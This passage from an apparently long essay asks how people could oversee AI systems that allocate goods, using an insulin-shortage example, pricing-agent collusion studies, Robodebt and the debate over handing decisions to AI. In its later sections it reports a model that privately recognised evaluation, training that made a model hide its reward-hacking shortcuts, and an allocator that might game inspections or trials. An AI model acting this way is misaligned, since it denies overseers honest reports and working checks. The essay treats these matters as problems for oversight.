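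The result for three sellers is surprising, since one would normally expect a third competitor to lower prices. Otherwise the table is fairly reassuring about markets with many different sellers. It is less reassuring about a town with two or three shops that all buy the same pricing service.

How a firm uses its model also affects prices, according to Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their main experiments, every customer buys from the cheaper seller, so competition should push the price almost down to cost. Older learning programs usually reached that level, although one common type kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Language models also kept prices high when they read the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. But when they read only a summary of past results and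 updated their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards cost.

When Bichler and colleagues paired models with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less. Both then sold above cost, though neither kept to a fixed price. The researchers conclude that a competition authority cannot judge a pricing system from the model and its instructions alone. It would also need to know how often the system updates its prices, what data it receives and which competitors it faces.

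All of these results come from simulations. Evidence from actual markets is mostly about older software. One study of German petrol stations, which Keppo and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. On the other side, Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that rents set with pricing software respond more to market conditions and can fall further in a downturn. Some theoretical models also suggest that better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut one another when they expect high demand.

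### What the price of 1.79 leaves out

In Fish and colleagues' market, firms that competed properly would also charge about 1.79 if each unit cost 1.37 to make instead of 1. An overseer who saw only the price might conclude that the product had become harder to make and send the firms more raw materials. This would do nothing, because the firms could already make more and were choosing not to.

Under the researchers' demand formula, customers buy about 94 units a round when both firms charge 1.47, and about 82 when both charge 1.79. The 12 units lost at the higher price would have gone to people willing to pay at least 1.47 for something that costs 1 to make. The sales figures don't show these people. They also don't show the threat of a price war, as long as both firms keep their prices up.

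If the overseer knew the firms' costs, she could see that the price was too high. Monitors in electricity markets already estimate a power station's costs from the price of gas. But this estimate is reliable only if the gas suppliers compete. If they also used software that kept prices up, the monitor's estimate of a fair price for electricity would be too high.

Access to the pricing software would help more. Nobody can put a human manager back in an earlier month to see what he would have charged if a rival had cut prices, but Fish and colleagues did almost exactly that with their models. A regulator that could demand the software and its records could run the same test. In this respect, software might be easier to oversee than people, although the regulator would have to reproduce the firm's set-up, including its competitors.

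### Buyers that are software

AI agents can also buy for people. A person might tell one to keep the house stocked with coffee and let it choose the brand and pay. If the agent knows the person well, its purchases could match their preferences better than a hurried trip to the shop would. It could also compare hundreds of sellers and switch to save a few cents. This would make undercutting more tempting for the petrol stations, since the cheaper one would win more customers before its rival responded.

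However, each purchase is now evidence of what the agent predicted its user would want, and the digital twins described earlier were often poor at predicting how one person differs from another. Separate shoppers' mistakes partly cancel out, but many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake. Suppose a million households want unscented washing powder, and their agents all misread the same label and order a scented one. Its maker sees a million sales and makes more. An overseer would think the powder was very popular, even though a single error had produced all the orders.

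Many of these households would notice the smell, and some would return the powder or tell their agents to stop buying it. Returns and corrections are therefore better evidence of what people want than the original sales, because they come from the people themselves. But people might never look closely at a small monthly subscription or a slightly worse insurance policy. They would also have trouble noticing if the agent favoured products from sellers who paid its developer. Users could still refuse any of these deals, so the prices would still be market prices, but they would contain less information about what users want.

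### When people do less of the earning and spending

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if AI systems took over most work and many economic decisions. They argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument begins with the economy and also covers culture and government.

American consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay, and she can usually pay because somebody wants her labour. People can also put deliberate pressure on the economy by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they think is harmful.

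If AI systems do the work more cheaply than people, most people lose their main source of income, and strikes put less pressure on employers. Companies would have strong reasons to switch. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that do not apply to software. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to one that did not.

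Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose households spend 70 out of a total of 100. After years of rapid growth, they spend 140 out of 1,000. They can buy twice as much, if prices have not risen, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

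Some prices would remain informative in the first case. Only people eat bread, so the price of bread would still depend on how much they wanted it. But households and data centres both use electricity, and if data centres bought most of it, the price would mainly reflect what electricity was worth to their operators. An overseer could see that electricity had become expensive and that GDP was growing quickly. To find out how much of the growth was for people's benefit, she would have to trace who was buying what, and for whom.

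Data centres already compete with households for some goods. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power and specialised labour. Their demand has pushed up prices, and buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more. This is weak evidence of disempowerment, since many people who pay more for a phone also use the AI services those data centres run.

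Companies might keep replacing staff with AI even if they foresee the loss of customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this as another externality. Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and one saves 30 by replacing staff who cost 100 with AI that costs 70. The former staff, who have not found other work, spend 50 less in this market, but only 5 of that would have gone to their old employer, so the decision looks profitable in the firm's accounts. If all ten firms do the same, each saves 30 and loses 50 in sales. In the model, this hurts owners as well as workers, and a tax on automation can correct it.

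### Whether human owners would still be in charge

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI systems do not own anything. When a data centre buys electricity, it spends its shareholders' money, and they expect a return that they can eventually spend on themselves. Firms have always bought most of their materials for other people's eventual benefit, as Hayek's can maker did with tin. On this view, people would still direct the economy, and automation would only change which people direct it.

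That is largely right as long as owners actually decide. But prices would then mostly reflect the wants of people who owned a lot of capital, which is the problem of Rosa and Henry on a much larger scale. Owners may also delegate more and more. If an AI system runs a company well and reinvests its profits for thirty years, the shareholders' wishes have little influence on what the company buys during that time. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This is their most speculative step, since governments would have to allow it or fail to prevent it.

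Redistribution would address much of the problem. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, suggests a public fund that gives everybody a stake in the growing income from capital, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. Households could then keep buying coffee without having to work, and its price would still respond to their choices. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such schemes could keep people prosperous, but expect humans to lose influence anyway if AI systems make more of the decisions. People who depended on the fund could also no longer strike, so they would need another way to defend their payments.

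The change has been small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and mixed effects on the labour market. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. That would be a very large change in a few years, but workers would still receive nearly half of all income.

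### Investment that runs ahead of demand

People's current purchases may already be a poor guide to where investment is going. In *Green Energy, AI and Planning*, Jayadev and Mason (2026) argue that the booms in American AI and Chinese solar panels are not responses to market demand. Solar manufacturers have kept expanding despite losses, and AI companies are building data centres far ahead of any profits that would justify them. Jayadev and Mason write that in both cases a small group of people (technology executives and venture capitalists in America, officials in China) decided what the future should look like and moved resources towards it.

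They see this as normal for finance. A loan lets a business hire workers and buy materials before its sales can pay for them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter compared such loans to "the order issued by the central bureau in the socialist state". Jayadev and Mason suggest that investment may be more centralised in American AI than in Chinese solar, where local governments compete with one another.

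Carollo and colleagues instead attribute the AI boom to current and expected demand for AI services. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The executives are therefore betting on what people will want, as Sony did with the Walkman, and unlike a Soviet ministry, they will lose a great deal of money if they are wrong.

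Jayadev and Mason are still right that current prices did not lead firms to build so much. Customers will eventually show whether the investment was a mistake, but perhaps only after the firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and used up chips and electricity that others wanted. If a government then rescued the firms, or if officials kept covering a solar manufacturer's losses, even this evidence might change nothing. The companies would have what Kornai called a soft budget constraint, even in an economy full of market prices.

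An economy can therefore lose oversight information even if it keeps all its prices. If memory chips become expensive, phone makers will use fewer of them, but an overseer cannot tell from the price whether the chips should have gone into phones. The price could be equally high because data centres were using the chips to provide services that millions of people valued, because the data centres' owners had made bad investments, or because the chip makers' pricing software had learned not to compete.

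## Other ways for people to check an AI allocator

When a price has several possible explanations, an overseer needs other evidence to choose between them. Under direct assignment, she might have no price at all and would have to rely entirely on other evidence.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (complaining) in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who switches bakeries does not have to explain why, and the bakery loses her money whether or not anybody there reads complaints. If she complains instead, she can say that the bread is stale, but this only helps if somebody listens.

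People can't leave a sole allocator for a competitor (exit), so it keeps the same number of customers however badly it performs, and an overseer learns nothing from that number. She has to depend on people's complaints (voice), which are weaker when nobody can threaten to leave.

One advantage of having everybody depend on a single allocator is that people who are good at complaining, such as judges and journalists, would depend on it too. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though its customers could switch to trucks. The government covered its losses, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who left were the ones most likely to have protested. Judges and journalists couldn't leave a single allocator, but it could keep them quiet by serving them well and everybody else badly.

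### An insulin shortage

Suppose 30,000 people in a region use insulin, and each needs a vial every three weeks, so the region needs 10,000 vials a week. Six thousand of these people moved there recently, and the national register still lists them at their old addresses. An AI allocator that relies on the register counts 24,000 patients and sends 8,000 vials a week, which is 20% too few. It sends the other 2,000 to the region the patients left, where the vials pile up.

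Pharmacies in the undersupplied region start with 20,000 vials in stock, enough to cover the gap for ten weeks. After that, some patients will go without insulin, which can kill a person with type 1 diabetes within days or weeks. Meanwhile, the allocator would have recorded delivering every vial it planned to.

### Complaints and appeals

Complaints work best for harm that people can recognise. Patients know when a pharmacy has no insulin, but they may not notice they are getting an inferior drug if nobody has told them about a better one. Some of the people worst affected are too ill to complain. If the allocator also handles complaints, it can close them too early or sort them under the wrong heading.

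The person who hears an appeal can reverse a decision, but usually only one at a time. A patient might win her appeal while the region still receives 8,000 vials a week. Her pharmacy would then have to give her a vial that another patient needed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a mistake can last even when people complain and win appeals. It used a simple automated calculation, not AI. The government took the yearly income in people's tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported earning while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight she was on benefits.

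The government introduced the scheme in 2015. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but officials did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. A later government from the rival party put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

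The victims had good evidence, since a payslip could show that the calculation was wrong, and many of them won their cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, while the scheme continued. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the department kept using the same method for everybody else.

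One of those agencies was the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The royal commission found that the departments had not given him a satisfactory answer on whether averaging was legal. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the commission's conclusion that he should have seriously considered getting legal advice, or at least formally recommended that the department get some. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts.

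An insulin shortage would probably get attention sooner, because patients would be in hospital, not just in debt. But someone would still have to notice that the complaints came from one region. An independent complaints office could publish the number of complaints from each region every week. If the allocator didn't resolve a complaint by a deadline, the office could refer it to a body with the power to change the allocation, much as Cybersyn's unresolved alerts were meant to go to a higher level. The royal commission also wanted a standing body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body could challenge a method without waiting for each victim to appeal.

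### Counting the vials

Inspectors could find the insulin shortage before any patient went without. Stocks in the region would fall from 20,000 vials to 18,000 after one week and 14,000 after three. A single low count might only mean that many patients had just collected their medicine, but that would probably not explain three weekly falls in a row. If inspectors also found stocks rising by 2,000 vials a week in the region the patients had left, they would have a strong clue to the cause.

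Physical counts are good for finding missing deliveries and false stock records, but they reveal little about the needs of people who don't get to a pharmacy, such as a patient who has stopped making the long trip to collect her insulin. They also can't show whether the medicine in stock was the right thing to buy.

The allocator cannot alter an inspector's count, but if it has the date of her visit, it can restock the pharmacy the day before. Inspectors should therefore choose pharmacies by lottery, arrive unannounced and keep their own records. They also need to report to someone who can act on their findings. A report to the allocator's owners might achieve no more than the Australian tribunal's rulings did, whereas a health authority with its own emergency stock could deliver insulin the same day.

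### Staff who can overrule the software

A regional warehouse manager who sees the shelves emptying could fix the problem herself if the software let her raise the allocation from 8,000 to 10,000. Anyone reading the log of overrides could also see that something needed investigating if managers in one region kept raising the same figure week after week.

Studies of real companies suggest that overrides sometimes help and sometimes do harm. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 software-generated sales forecasts that staff at four companies could adjust. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments usually helped more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. The insulin manager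 would be raising a forecast, so a supervisor who knew this research might wrongly overrule her.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of car parts, where merchants could override software that helped decide what to stock. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, raising it for products whose sales were still growing but lowering it for established products. This is roughly what one would expect if people know things about new situations, which would include a sudden movement of patients, that past data do not yet show.

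The most encouraging result for oversight comes from a county child-welfare service in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A software fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which helped them rely less on the wrong scores.

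An insulin manager who sees only the allocator's own screen would have no such advantage. Managers who expect rationing also have a reason to raise every figure. The log would then show upward overrides everywhere, and no one could use it to identify the region that is really short. The allocator could also learn to anticipate overrides and send less to managers who usually ask for more.

Albania seems at first to have reversed these roles. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave ministerial rank to Diella, an AI system meant to fight corruption in government contracts. Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) describes in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

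The government says people will still make the purchasing decisions, and it does not describe Diella as awarding contracts. The reviewers would then be officials, mainly at a central purchasing body that United Nations procurement staff advise. In a speech on the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* page, Rama said that work on a new electronic purchasing system was only about to start. He said Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and was being prepared to help at every stage, including writing specifications and assessing bids. In November 2026 Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

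By then the agency that developed Diella was itself under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation does not prove guilt, and the alleged scheme does not show that Diella gave bad advice, but the case shows why the people who build such a system should not be the only ones who check it.

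In the government's defence, Rama also cites figures showing that only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025. That is useful evidence of competition, and outsiders can check it without Diella. But it cannot rule out bid-rigging, because conspiring companies can submit bids they intend to lose.

### Randomised trials

A randomized trial might reveal bad allocations that cause so little harm to each person that nobody complains. Suppose a health ministry wants to compare the AI's allocation of insulin with a simpler rule that sends each region what it used last year. It could randomly choose 25 of its 50 regions to use the AI, have the rest use the simpler rule, and compare how many people in each group go to hospital with diabetic emergencies. If the AI caused 3% more emergencies, the trial might detect the increase, though no single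 doctor would notice it.

A trial is much worse at finding an error in one place. If each half of the country has 25 regions of equal size, a 20% shortfall in one region is 0.8% of what its half needs, and comparing averages would probably miss it. The ministry also could not ethically cut insulin below patients' known needs as a test, so it would have to compare two allocations that both seemed adequate, or distribute spare vials at random.

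An allocator that knew which regions were in the trial could favour them, and it might work this out without being told. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes indicated that it was being evaluated when its written output did not mention this. Hospitals should therefore record the outcomes, and the trial should look as much like ordinary business as possible.

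### Bringing back some exit

Governments could also give people somewhere else to go, even if a single AI system handled most of the supply.

People could auction part of the supply for tokens, as Feeding America does with food. Suppose the allocator assigns 95% of each region's estimated need, auctions the rest, and gives each region tokens in proportion to the same estimates. The short region receives 7,600 vials of insulin and wants 2,400 more. Its pharmacies would spend all their tokens, and an overseer could see them bidding far more for insulin than the region with the surplus. But the allocator's mistake would also have reduced their token budget, which at the average price would buy only about 400 vials, so the auction would reveal the shortage but do little to relieve it. It would not reveal a need that the pharmacies had failed to notice, and the allocator could weaken it by issuing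 fewer tokens or holding back the goods that people most wanted.

A competing allocator could catch the error earlier. If it based its forecasts on pharmacies' records of who had collected insulin, it would find 30,000 patients in the region, and the two systems would disagree before the first truck left. If it used the same register, it would repeat the mistake, and the agreement between the systems would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

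Disagreements also take work to resolve. With 50 regions and 2,000 medicines, each system makes 100,000 forecasts. If harmless differences caused a large disagreement in 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 to investigate, and they might check hundreds before reaching the insulin shortage. Letting a region switch allocators would give each system's developers a reason to get its forecasts right, but a region might also switch to whichever system promised it the most. The dominant allocator could also make a rival look bad by withholding data from it.

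A retained market would let pharmacies and patients buy insulin from independent suppliers. As stocks fell in the region with the shortage, the price would rise, which would alert outsiders and give suppliers a reason to send more. The price would not reflect the needs of people who could not afford it. As with trucks in Nigeria, the market might also leave the richest and best-connected patients with less reason to complain about the public supply, because they would be buying their own insulin. If the allocator then estimated needs from the number of people still collecting public insulin, it might cut the region's allotment again. To prevent this, it would have to keep counting patients who buy elsewhere.

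### The allocator's own explanations

An overseer could ask why the region gets 8,000 vials. A useful answer would be that the register lists 24,000 patients and each needs a vial every three weeks. A local doctor who knew about the new arrivals could then correct the number of patients without understanding the rest of the system. An answer such as "the allocation meets the needs of all registered patients" would be true but unhelpful. A published shadow price wouldn't help either, because it would be zero in a model where 8,000 vials are enough.

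The doctor can check the patient count, but other reasons may be impossible to check from outside, and an AI system's account of its own reasoning can be wrong or incomplete. Training can make this worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by accident to what the model wrote while reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not stop taking them.

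*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety documents. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the answers associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

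This was a small run and wasn't part of any released model, but it is a warning for anyone who trains an allocator to explain itself. Suppose officials give low marks to explanations that mention cost as a reason for refusing treatment. The allocator might learn to base refusals on other things, or just to leave cost out of its explanations, and the officials would see the same improvement either way.

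Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary language, and a third model to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. But the training directly rewards only the reconstruction, not a faithful or readable description, so the researchers check their findings by other methods. If a description suggested that an allocator was treating a region as unimportant, an auditor could look for evidence in the deliveries.

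Methods like this are becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that more of a model's reasoning may happen outside its written output. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The company already runs monitors that use models' internal activity, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

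For the insulin error, rerunning the software would be more reliable than any explanation. An auditor could change the register to 30,000 patients and see how many vials the allocator sends. If it sends 10,000, the formula works and the register is wrong. She would need access to the system and a reason to suspect the register.

### Which check would come first

The table assumes that each check works reasonably well and that nobody has yet corrected the register.

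| Check | When it could first show the insulin shortage | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forecast from pharmacy records | Before the first delivery | A regulator, after finding out which forecast is right |
| The allocator's explanation | Before the first delivery, if it gives the patient count and a local doctor reads it | Whoever can correct the register |
| Unannounced stock counts | Weeks 1 to 3 | A health authority with emergency stock |
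| Staff overrides | When a manager notices stocks falling | The manager, at once |
| Token auction | When pharmacies start bidding for more | The pharmacies, as far as their tokens go |
| Retained market | When pharmacies start buying privately | Suppliers, and buyers with enough money |
| Complaints from patients | Around week 10 | A complaints body or court that can change the allotment |
| Randomised trial | At the end of the trial, if at all | The ministry, by changing the rule |

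The rival forecast could come first, but it would show only that two systems disagreed. Stock counts would probably give the earliest evidence strong enough to act on, leaving at least seven weeks to move insulin from the region that had too much. The warehouse manager could act faster than anyone else if she had permission and could see the shelves herself.

A different error would change the order. If the allocator sent every region enough insulin, but of a slightly less effective kind, no shelves would run empty and managers would have no reason to intervene. The randomised trial, last in the table, might then be the only check that found the error.

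### Whether to hand over the decision at all

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should give to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios news article, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also cited an idea that would amount to an AI allocator for the whole economy. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles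 derived from human values.

Leaders at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about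 human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Allocation falls partly on each side of Amodei's distinction. Forecasting a region's insulin use and routing the trucks are tasks, but deciding who goes without in a shortage is a political choice. In the insulin example, nobody made that choice. Who went without depended on an out-of-date register, while the software carried out what looked like a routine task.

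The comparison with cars also depends on police, hospitals and insurers being able to count crashes without the manufacturer's help. Supporters of a handover would need similar evidence about an allocator, from stock counts and hospital records it did not control. Those who want people to stay in charge need it too, because an official who signs off 8,000 vials every week is formally in control but will still approve the shortage if all her figures come from the allocator.
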